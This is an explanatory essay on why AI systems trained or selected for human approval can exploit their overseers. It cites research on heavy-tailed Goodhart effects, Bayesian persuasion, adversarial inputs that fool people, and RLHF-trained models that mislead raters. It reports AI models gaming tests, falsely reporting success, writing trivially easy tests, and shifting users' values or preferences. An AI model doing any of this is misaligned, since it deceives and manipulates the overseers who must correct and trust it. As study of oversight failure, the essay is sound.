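More searching always helped in the first example, but in the second it eventually destroyed the whole benefit. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, trace this kind of difference to the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target.)

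Human height has light tails and wealth has heavy ones. If two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both are probably tall. If their fortunes add up to a billion dollars, one of them is probably very rich and the other ordinary. Similarly, when value and error both have light tails, an action with an extreme rating usually has a fair amount of each. When error has a much heavier tail than value, an action with an extreme rating is usually an ordinary one with an enormous error.

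Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a precise version. They model selection as accepting any action whose rating is at least t, and ask what happens as t rises without limit. They assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. X must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: when two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. The tail of V must also be sufficiently lighter than that of X, so that for some p > 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero. Under these assumptions,

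E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

The selected actions are then no better on average than random ones, however high their ratings.

A good action can have almost no advantage over a worthless one in reaching an extreme rating. Suppose a rating is the action's worth plus the overseer's error, and the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. To reach a rating of 1,000, an action worth 0 needs an error of 1,000, while an action worth 2 needs one of 998. The better action is only about 0.6% more likely to reach 1,000. If errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the required rating is 10, the action worth 2 is about 80 million times more likely to reach it.

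Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for errors with very light tails, including normally distributed errors. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, and the true value V is independent of the error X and has a finite average but no upper limit, then the expected true value of the selected actions grows without bound.

Thomas and Kwa apply the model to people rating AI-written plans for making AI safe. If the raters' errors have much heavier tails than the plans' true quality and are independent of it, strong selection achieves nothing. But Thomas and Kwa call independence a very strong assumption, since an elaborate plan may be both more consequential and harder to judge. Some excellent plans may also be easier to check, as formal proofs are. A review published with the post objects that a proposal containing superhumanly clever manipulation would break the usual link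 between quality and rating in a way that looks nothing like independent noise.

The reassuring result depends heavily on value and error being independent. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, a judge rates very good and very bad actions perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors that average zero when rating middling ones. The very highest ratings then go almost entirely to middling actions. Selecting for high ratings never does worse than choosing at random if value and error are independent, but it can if they aren't.

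Bounding the rating scale does not solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophe they describe, and ratings from 0 to 1 are bounded. But the ratings in the table were also bounded, and true value still fell to the random level. On a bounded scale, the outcome depends on whether the highest-rated actions are mostly good or mostly overrated.

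Light-tailed errors can also mislead a search if they depend on whether an answer is right. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right answers that score higher on average, by a gap g, and wrong answers whose scores have a larger standard deviation, by d. With normal distributions, picking the best-scoring answer first improves accuracy and later reduces it. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

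n = exp(g² / 2d²).

With g = 1 and d = 0.25, this happens at about 3,000 candidates. With d = 0.5, it happens at about seven.

### Training with a limit on change

Companies that train chatbots on human ratings usually penalise the new model for moving too far from the original one. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed.

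Suppose again that errors exceed x with probability 1/x³. An error of more than a million then has a chance of one in 10¹⁸. If training raises that chance to one in 100,000, the average rating rises by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003, hundreds of times smaller than that from always picking the better of two answers. With rarer and larger errors, the same gain requires even less divergence. The model behaves as before almost all the time, so its average usefulness hardly changes.

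This shows that such a model exists, but training might not find it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of n answers avoids this severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, because the reward can grow only as a power of log n. Taking the best of 1,000 answers will almost never find something that occurs once in 10¹⁸. Even so, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that staying close to a model that predicts a trusted agent's behaviour does not reliably limit an advanced system.

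There is limited evidence on how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs trained to predict human ratings and used in place of the raters. One of them scored 16,000 answers from a chatbot, and the scores were approximately normal, with no sign of heavy tails. A search for high-scoring strings of text found no extreme rewards either. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that optimising hard against small reward models eventually makes the results worse, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and value depend on each other. All these results come from reward models, and human raters may make different errors.

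The overseer could limit the search, but the ratings don't show where to stop. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a way to set the limit, but the method requires examples whose true outcomes are known, and these are scarce for questions of value. The overseer could instead choose at random from, say, the top-rated thousandth of candidates. However many candidates there are, this makes any flawed one at most a thousand times more likely to be chosen than if the overseer chose at random from all of them. A flaw present in one in a million candidates would then turn up, on average, at most once in a thousand choices.

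The drawback is that the agent gives up the very best plans, and Dai worried that less cautious systems would then outcompete it. Christiano thought that searching for the highest-rated action was too useful to abandon, so people would have to fix the overseer's vulnerabilities anyway. Dai replied that an overseer could at least run such searches more safely than a training process, because she can decide case by case how many candidates to consider.

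### Nobody has to intend it

Dai pointed out that an overseer cannot prevent every attack by reading the agent's reasoning and rejecting any plan to mislead her. The agent might be thinking about something unrelated to her, and that line of thought might happen to trigger a flaw in her evaluation that leads her to rate it highly. Training strengthens whatever comes before a high rating, so it would strengthen this line of thought too. The agent's reasoning would contain no hostile plan for her to reject, because the search that found the flaw took place in the training process.

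Another researcher replied that training usually changes a model gradually, so the overseer could inspect earlier versions and retrain from just before the problem appeared. Being unsure would be reason enough to retrain. But he accepted that this fails if a series of acceptable-looking versions can lead to one that fools her. Dai doubted that future training methods would always be gradual. The reply seems strongest for mistakes the overseer would recognise if somebody pointed them out. If she has a systematic error, she will misjudge every version in the same way.

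Dai was more optimistic about training an AI to imitate good answers than about training it to earn high ratings, because imitation doesn't reward the AI for finding flaws in the evaluation. Christiano doubted that imitation alone could compete.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a related argument about using AI to do safety research. They assume that the AI agents are not secretly sabotaging the work, but still expect errors in "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes tend to be those that reviewers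 are least likely to catch.

Review can leave behind mostly the mistakes that reviewers are bad at catching. Suppose 100 research reports each contain one mistake. Ninety of the mistakes are obvious, and reviewers catch 95% of those. The other ten are subtle, and reviewers catch 10%. After one round of review, four or five obvious mistakes and nine subtle ones remain, so the subtle share has risen from a tenth to about two-thirds. If the same reviewers look again, they catch about 38% of what is left, compared with 86.5% the first time. Training on the reviewers' approval goes further than filtering, because it also makes the AI produce more work like the reports that passed.

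Human researchers also want reviewers to approve of their work, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI research is under more pressure to win approval. They expect AI mistakes to be less familiar to reviewers, and some AI arguments to be too difficult for any human to follow. Mistakes may also be correlated. Suppose an AI system is unsafe, and each of ten papers has a 30% chance of failing to show this. The chance that all ten fail is about six in a million if the failures are independent, but 30% if one shared false assumption makes them all fail together.

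Science has often recovered from shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research has less room for such correction, because a mistake might become clear only after somebody has released a dangerous system.

Their evidence that current models make such errors is stronger than their evidence about concealment. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But people detected these failures, and the authors agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They predict from how training works that the surviving errors will become harder to see, but they have not measured this.

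### Truthful evidence and a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a perfectly rational overseer can end up serving someone else's aims even when she is given only true information. In their example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no further evidence she acquits everyone.

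The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which forensic tests to run. The judge knows the design, and the prosecutor must report the result honestly. Suppose the investigation flags every guilty defendant and also a fraction x of the innocent ones. The probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The judge convicts a flagged defendant if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. If x is the share of innocent defendants the investigation flags, this requires 0.7x ≤ 0.3, or x ≤ 3/7. The prosecutor chooses x = 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation flags all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60.

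No investigation could do better for him. The judge's estimate of the probability of guilt, averaged over the possible results, must equal the 30% she started with. If she convicts only when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, she can convict at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the time.

The judge reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't make her more accurate. Without it, she would have acquitted all 100 defendants and been right about the 70 who were innocent. After it, she convicts all 30 guilty defendants but also 30 innocent ones, so she is still right 70 times out of 100, and all her errors now favour the prosecutor.

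An AI that chose which tests to run on its own proposals could have the same kind of influence. The overseer can protect herself by choosing the tests. A stricter standard also helps. If the judge required 90% confidence, the prosecutor could get at most 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33%, of defendants convicted. If the overseer gave a rating exactly proportional to her confidence, no choice of tests could raise her average rating, because it can't raise her average confidence. A yes-or-no decision can be influenced because it has a threshold, and the prosecutor can design the evidence to bring the judge's confidence just up to it.

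In the model, the prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result once he has it. A real persuader may be able to do both, and a real overseer may not know how the evidence was selected.

### Christiano's defence of maximisation

Christiano's *In defense of maximization* considers the danger of seeking the highest approval. It describes a hypothetical system that usually acts without human involvement, though an overseer occasionally reviews an action before the system takes it. The system always chooses the action the overseer would approve of most if they reviewed it.

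Christiano described several ways in which the best-rated action could exploit the overseer. It might be easy to misunderstand, leading her to expect impossibly good results. It might come with an argument that persuades her by exploiting human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely viewing the proposal might compromise her computer and give the system control of the approval signal. Christiano thought it would be unfortunate to build a system that actively looked for such actions, whatever their likelihood, and acknowledged that an approval-maximiser does this.

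Christiano's main reply was that the overseer rates actions, not the outcomes that follow. A system that seeks good-looking outcomes can make a long series of moves that nobody understands, including ones that interfere with how people measure the result. If the overseer has to approve each action in advance, a strange plan gets no approval unless she can see why its next step is good. She could still misunderstand a proposal or be attacked by it, but Christiano considered this a much smaller problem.

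Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind later tested a version of this idea in *MONA*. They trained agents to maximise the reward for the current step plus the overseer's judgement of how useful that step would be later. Ordinary training also counts the rewards that actually follow. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, which raised its measured reward while its real performance stayed low. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

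This supports Christiano's claim that judging actions leaves less room for error. But Farquhar and colleagues show that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current action, for example by misleading the rater. MONA therefore doesn't prevent flattery, where a single pleasing reply earns a high rating. MONA also keeps an agent from learning excellent strategies that are too strange for the overseer to approve of. The multi-step cheating could return when approval depended on outcomes. This dependence is hard to avoid entirely, since people often approve of an action because similar ones have worked before.

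Christiano also replies that comparably powerful AIs could help the overseer notice misunderstandings, and that slightly weaker ones could look for problems in the approval process before she used it. She could also judge the agent's internal steps and refuse to approve of any that searched for ways to exploit her. At the lowest level, the parts that carry out those steps would have to be simple enough to be weaker than she is. Judging the steps would discourage deliberate exploitation, but training could still favour an innocent-looking line of thought that happened to trigger a flaw.

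Christiano had no credible, concrete scenario in which maximising approval seemed especially dangerous, and he thought his safeguards might be enough. His biggest open question was whether approval could organise a system's internal behaviour. He did not think the concern ruled out the approach, but said he would be more comfortable with approval-directed systems that didn't look for clever ways to exploit their users.

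## How people respond to engineered images, choices and answers

Dai inferred from machine learning that people have adversarial inputs, and researchers can test much of that claim directly. They search for an input they expect will make people respond wrongly, show it to volunteers and count the errors. Most of this work uses pictures, partly because people rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a dog. Other experiments have steered people's choices in simple games or asked people to check answers from an AI that had been rewarded in training for sounding right, but none of this research tried to change people's values.

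### Pictures seen for an instant

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether alterations that fool image classifiers also affect people. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 70 milliseconds, then pressed one of two buttons to label it, for example as "cat" or "dog". Some pictures carried an alteration that made classifiers confuse the two. Others carried the same alteration flipped upside down, which degrades a picture about as much but hardly affects a classifier.

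People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on the controls, where the alteration was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to reanalyse the same data, and reports an average increase in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points.

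Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the alteration did more than make pictures hard to see. A participant might see an aeroplane, altered so that neural networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Both answers were wrong, but people chose "dog" more than half the time. This bias was statistically significant only among the quicker answers.

People who could look for as long as they liked generally weren't fooled. Slower processing in the brain may correct a mistaken first impression, which would make people harder to fool than networks. But Elsayed and colleagues point out that some adversarial images may fool even unhurried people, and that a search guided by these networks may miss them because the networks lack the brain's many feedback connections. An overseer with several hours to consider an action can rely on the extra time for protection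 only if the first explanation is right.

### Pictures seen without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. Networks rated one version as more cat-like and the other as more like something else, such as a truck. Across this and two similar experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants' choices matched the networks' ratings roughly 54% to 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

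The effect was detectable even when no pixel changed by more than two steps on a 256-level brightness scale. At that limit, people's choices matched the alteration 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the pictures. Participants' answers about the same pair depended on which object the researchers asked about, so they weren't simply picking the clearer picture.

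Adversarial alterations influence people even when they can take their time looking, but only slightly. The effect didn't require anyone to believe that an omelette was a cat, and when the researchers asked directly what a picture showed, people made relatively few errors even with the strongest alterations. A shift of two percentage points could matter to an advertiser with ten million viewers, but it would change a single overseer's verdict only if she was almost indifferent to begin with.

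### Better models of people find larger errors

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found far larger effects by guiding the search with a different kind of network, one trained to resist adversarial pictures. They showed the resulting pictures, each for 200 milliseconds, to 119 crowd workers and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen.

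Gaziv and colleagues altered each photograph by at most 30 units on the usual measure of image difference. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130 units, and random changes of up to 30 don't affect people's answers. Yet with the engineered changes, about 90% of answers no longer matched the animal in the original photograph. When the researchers aimed for one particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary network had no such targeted effect.

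The method also worked on pictures collected from the internet and social media, where people chose the intended animal 55% of the time. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. But an alteration typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted the networks.

Engineers had made these networks robust to protect them, which also made them better guides to what people see. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes this as mildly good news for AI safety, because it suggests that better training can bring a machine's categories close to ours. But this closeness also means that inputs that fool the machine fool us too. Veerabadran and colleagues found a weaker sign of this. When people compared two altered pictures, they favoured those made with a newer type of network that relies more on shape, as human vision does. If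 the pattern extends beyond vision, an AI that predicts its overseer more accurately will serve her better and also be better at finding her mistakes.

Gaziv's participants may not have made mistakes, though. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* observes that searching for an adversarial picture against a robust classifier amounts to searching for the smallest change in what the picture really looks like. If everyone who studied an altered dog at leisure called it a bird, "bird" might be the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues could say that their participants were wrong because unhurried viewers still saw the original animal. Gaziv and colleagues did not test unlimited viewing, so their result shows that small changes can redirect people's quick judgements, but not how many of those judgements people would keep if they had longer to look.

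Another well-known experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone asked people to work out how a machine had labelled various adversarial pictures. In one version, 87% of participants did better than chance. But they were guessing the machine's answers, so the result doesn't show that they made the same mistakes themselves. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues later found that even this agreement fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of pictures and the answer options. Much of the agreement apparently came from educated guesses based on features such as colour.

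*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures designed to lie on the border between two categories for a network, which different people see differently. It also reports matching networks to this variation with a limited amount of data about people's responses. Some pictures might therefore divide a panel of overseers. Other pictures would shift all the members' judgments in the same direction, as Veerabadran and colleagues found with separate groups of participants, and adding more members wouldn't cancel out the resulting error.

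### Steering choices in a game

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020) that an AI can learn to steer people in simple games by practising on a model of them. They trained a network to predict how people play, trained an AI to steer this simulated player, and then had the AI play against new people.

In the first game, players chose repeatedly between two squares and sometimes received a one-cent reward. Before each choice, the AI decided which squares would pay, but over the whole game it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. A player therefore had no reason overall to prefer either square. Yet 157 crowd workers chose the AI's target square 70% of the time on average, not far below the 76.4% the AI had achieved against the simulated player.

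The steering was specific to human players. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second AI to steer a standard learning algorithm. This AI got the algorithm to choose the target about 73% of the time, but got the simulated human to choose it only 58% of the time.

In the next game, which tested attention, players pressed a key whenever a common shape appeared and held back when a rare one did. The 139 players who saw the shapes in an order chosen by the AI made 11.7 errors on average in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This is a modest harm, but the AI controlled only the order and received no information about how players were doing.

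Dezfouli and colleagues also had people invest money with a partner who could choose how much to return. One AI, trained to maximize its own earnings, played 209 people and earned significantly more than a partner who returned random amounts. Another, trained to even out the two players' earnings, played 155 people and narrowed the gap. An overseer who learned only that an AI was steering her choices would not know whether it was exploiting or helping her.

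It would be an exaggeration to say that any of these games corrupted the players. In the game with the squares, people favoured the option that had paid them more often, which was sensible given what they had seen. The AI had selected misleading evidence for them, and unlike the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, they did not know that it had been selected. The stakes were also tiny, and the AI controlled all the feedback the players received.

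### A simple rule does as well

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to find out whether quantitative models influence choices better than general psychological principles do. The competition used much the same game with two squares, with the same limit of 25 rewards for each. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report the results from 3,521 crowd workers. Their own entry won. It used only a rule based on the idea that people are drawn to regular patterns, without a trained model of the player.

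Players facing this rule chose its target 69.8% of the time, nearly the same rate as Dezfouli's trained AI achieved. The two never competed directly, and their players came from different pools, but the similarity suggests that steering people doesn't require a powerful optimiser. It is also mildly reassuring that the AI's much more elaborate search found nothing clearly better in this game, though a game with two buttons may leave little more to find.

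The influence cost people money. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. The steered players rarely tried the other square, so they rarely discovered that it paid equally often. Responses varied widely, and some players hardly favoured the target at all.

Ordinary attempts to influence behaviour have much smaller effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a review of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, such as making one option the default. After correcting for the tendency of failed studies to go unpublished, the review estimated their average effect at 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The winning rule had an effect of 1.16. The tasks were very different, so the ratio between these figures means little. But a nudge usually changes one feature of one decision, while the competition's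 rule responded to a player 100 times in a row and controlled everything the player learned. An AI that briefs the same overseer every day and observes her reactions is more like the rule than a nudge.

Researchers have only recently begun to study detection as a topic of its own. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, replaces the opaque model of the player with a very small one that people can inspect, and uses it to explain how steering works in these games. It also proposes a way to audit a reward schedule for covert steering. However, overseers mostly receive reports and arguments, which nobody can write out as a reward schedule.

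### Answers that convince the people checking them

Rating an AI's answers is much closer to an overseer's real work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens to raters when training rewards an AI for pleasing people like them. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human ratings.)

Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, answered questions about long passages. For each question, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and the reader had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten other students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. Participants earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before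 or after the training.

Wen and colleagues used three training signals. For the reading questions, one signal came from a program that imitated people's ratings of similar arguments, and another from a program that had learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the signal was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because the students' own checks tended to be simple. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

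| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the answers became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

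The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the untrained model's and used more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student thought of. One of them passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

The time limit makes it harder to generalize from this result to a careful overseer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's account of the passage. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary their raters' ability, and they note that feedback more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong might be more robust.

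Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection, about the training, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code in 2026 and found what they call major bugs, which they think made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They say the bugs may explain much of the original result. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model some incentive to mislead people.

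This undermines the claim that ordinary training produced misleading answers without anyone intending it, and makes the study poor evidence about how readily a company's standard training would find weaknesses in raters. It weakens the evidence about people much less, because real readers and programmers examined the answers with money at stake and accepted many more of the wrong ones, however the model came to write them. The study is still good evidence that hurried raters have exploitable weaknesses.

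*When AI Persuades* (2026) tests the effect of an AI's explanation separately from that of its answer. An adversary changed only how the explanation was framed, while the model and its predictions stayed the same. A persuasive explanation kept people's trust high even when the answer was wrong. Because the framing was deliberate, this is further evidence about human weakness, not about what training produces by accident.

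### How far the comparison with machines holds

People and neural networks respond to altered images more similarly than most people would have guessed before 2018. Some of the same alterations affect both, and in the same direction. Veerabadran and colleagues think this is because both have become sensitive to the same subtle regularities in natural images. They doubt that it is because the networks resemble the brain's anatomy, since two quite different network designs both predicted people's choices.

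They also cite a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial inputs if its inputs have many dimensions and it sometimes errs on noisy or naturally varying ones. People do make such errors, so if the argument is right, they are unlikely to be immune. It doesn't follow that anyone can find these adversarial inputs, or that they resemble the ones that fool machines.

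Dai's picture of sensible behaviour as a small island fits Gaziv's results fairly well. Nearly every photograph tested could be changed slightly so that people who saw it for less than a second called it a different animal, although random changes of the same size had no effect. With unlimited time, Veerabadran's participants shifted their choices only slightly and still knew what they were looking at. More time therefore seems to widen the range of images that people judge sensibly, at least against pictures found with the networks of 2023. The results from readers who had three minutes with a long passage can't show whether slow, explicit reasoning gives similar protection against a bad argument.

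The evidence is probably strongest that methods developed on a stand-in for people also work on real people. The image researchers searched with neural networks, Dezfouli and colleagues practised on a simulated player, and Wen's model trained against a substitute for human ratings. In each case, what worked on the stand-in also worked, usually less well, on people who had taken no part in building it. This matters a great deal for approval-directed agents, whose models of their overseers would be much more detailed stand-ins than any of these.

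No experiment here directly supports extending the comparison to values. Crowd workers who misname an animal or favour a square haven't changed what they care about. A test of values would also need an agreed standard of error, as the picture experiments had in the answers people gave when they weren't rushed.

Developers make an image classifier robust by training it on altered pictures with the correct labels. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued that to make an AI's grasp of human values robust in the same way, developers would have to ask people to judge very strange situations, and that nobody knows how reliable those judgments would be.

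## Gradual change in an overseer's values

The experiments with pictures and games lasted minutes, and somebody chose each input for its effect. An overseer's values could also change over months of ordinary work in which each message had too little effect to do harm by itself. Checking messages one at a time would then find nothing.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, use an example from control engineering in which a car is driving fast towards stopped traffic. Accelerating does not cause a collision immediately, but it can bring the car to a point where no amount of braking will prevent one. They argue that a person and an AI form a feedback loop in which the AI's outputs change the person and the person's responses affect what the AI does next, so safety similarly depends on where the whole sequence leads. Applying this to an overseer's values is harder, because nobody has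 defined a ruined set of values as clearly as a car crash.

### Dai's routes, step by step

Dai suggested several ways even a helpful AI might change people's values for the worse. He only sketched them, so the intermediate steps need filling in.

One way an overseer's values can change is through gaining power. Suppose an AI lets her do in an afternoon what used to take a committee a year. She formed her habits of judgement when colleagues could object, and those colleagues may have helped keep her decisions decent. Her first few decisions go well, or at least she hears no complaints, and she gets used to deciding alone.

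Facing new kinds of decisions can also gradually change an overseer's values, even if she gains no new power. If she meets five new kinds of decision a week and has time to think properly about only two, after a year 156 of her policies will rest on guesses. One bad guess may do little damage, but people treat their past decisions as precedents, so a guess can become a principle within months.

An overseer's values can also change through exposure to something that part of her motivation cannot resist, such as a much more addictive game. At first she plays against her better judgement and knows it. The game takes up hours she used to spend on people and projects she cared about, and these may gradually come to matter less to her. Eventually she may stop regarding the habit as a lapse, without anyone having given her an argument she could examine and reject.

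The AI may also be honestly trying to find out what its overseer most wants. It offers several possibilities, sees which she likes best and then offers variations on that one. Like any search for high approval, this tends to find things she overrates. But here she also lives with her choice for a while, which can change her tastes, and the next round starts from the tastes she has by then.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome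 when she made the request.

### A model in which preferences change

To study which Alice the assistant should have served, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. The standard model contains a set of situations s, a set of actions a, the probabilities that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function R that scores each step. The AI looks for the way of choosing actions that has the highest expected total score.

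In the extended model, the person also has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can get different scores from the same person at different times. An action can change the person as well as the situation, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

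The AI influences the overseer if θ tends to change differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. This definition includes accidental side effects, so it fits Dai's worry about AIs that don't intend harm.

In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his usual self. The usual Bob scores each step at 10 if the AI does nothing and −100 if it shows him the theories. The converted Bob scores a step at −100 if the AI does nothing and 100 if it shows him the theories.

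Suppose each step is a day, Bob starts as his usual self, and the AI is planning for ten days. If each day's score is the rating Bob gives it at the time, never showing him the theories scores 10 × 10 = 100. Always showing them scores −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800, so the AI converts him. Over two days, the AI would not show him the theories, because never showing them would score 20 and always showing them would score 0.

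Diana's case has the same numbers. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana dislikes nudges, but a nudge makes her energetic, and energetic Diana wants more of them. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, while many would think Diana benefits. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have. The table applies them to the ten-day example, where "acting" means showing Bob the theories or nudging Diana.

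| What the AI maximises | Score for never acting | Score for always acting | Choice for both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at the time | 100 | 800 | Acts |
| Approval looking back from the end | 100 | 1,000 | Acts |
| Approval by the starting values | 100 | −1,000 | Does nothing |
| Approval by the values the person would have had without the AI | 100 | −1,000 | Does nothing |
| Approval at the time, with influence forbidden | 100 | Not allowed | Does nothing |
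| Approval of the next step only | 10 | −100 | Does nothing |
| Improvement by the standards of every version of the person | 100 or −1,000 | −1,000 or 1,000 | Does nothing |
| Approval by one version that the designers choose | 100 or −1,000 | −1,000 or 1,000 | Depends on the version |

The AI will convert Bob if it acts and leave Diana on the sofa if it does nothing. The designers could pick the usual Bob and the energetic Diana, but then they would be deciding for themselves which changes are welcome, when they wanted the objective to determine that.

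Using a person's starting values also causes problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. Updating the AI's record of his preferences might not help, because Bob, once converted, may say that he wants to stay as he is. Serving someone's starting values can also change them. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and he then finds that he dislikes it.

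One could object that the outcome depends on the scores chosen for Bob. If he dreaded conversion, he could have scored it at −10,000, and adding up the daily scores would then have protected him. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores too, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean as much before conversion as after it, which philosophers dispute. Carroll and colleagues use these deliberately simple examples only to show that each objective fails in at least one case. The objectives fail even though the AI in the model knows exactly how the person will change, which no real system would.

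### Where approval fits in

Christiano's Arthur comes closest to maximising approval of only the next step, so he has no reason to change Hugh's values to win future approval. This is an advantage over an AI that adds up approval over months, but it doesn't protect Hugh against changes that begin elsewhere. If a friend, another company's AI or the job itself has already changed Hugh's values, Arthur may help to keep them that way.

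An AI that looks only one step ahead can miss later harm. Clickbait, for example, gets high approval at first but later leaves readers disillusioned. An AI with a longer horizon could take that harm into account, but it could also use slower kinds of influence and would have more time to benefit from them.

Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. They prove that an AI that maximizes the sum of the approval it receives at each moment will cause the change if its horizon is long enough and average approval after the change can be higher than any it could earn by leaving the person alone. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

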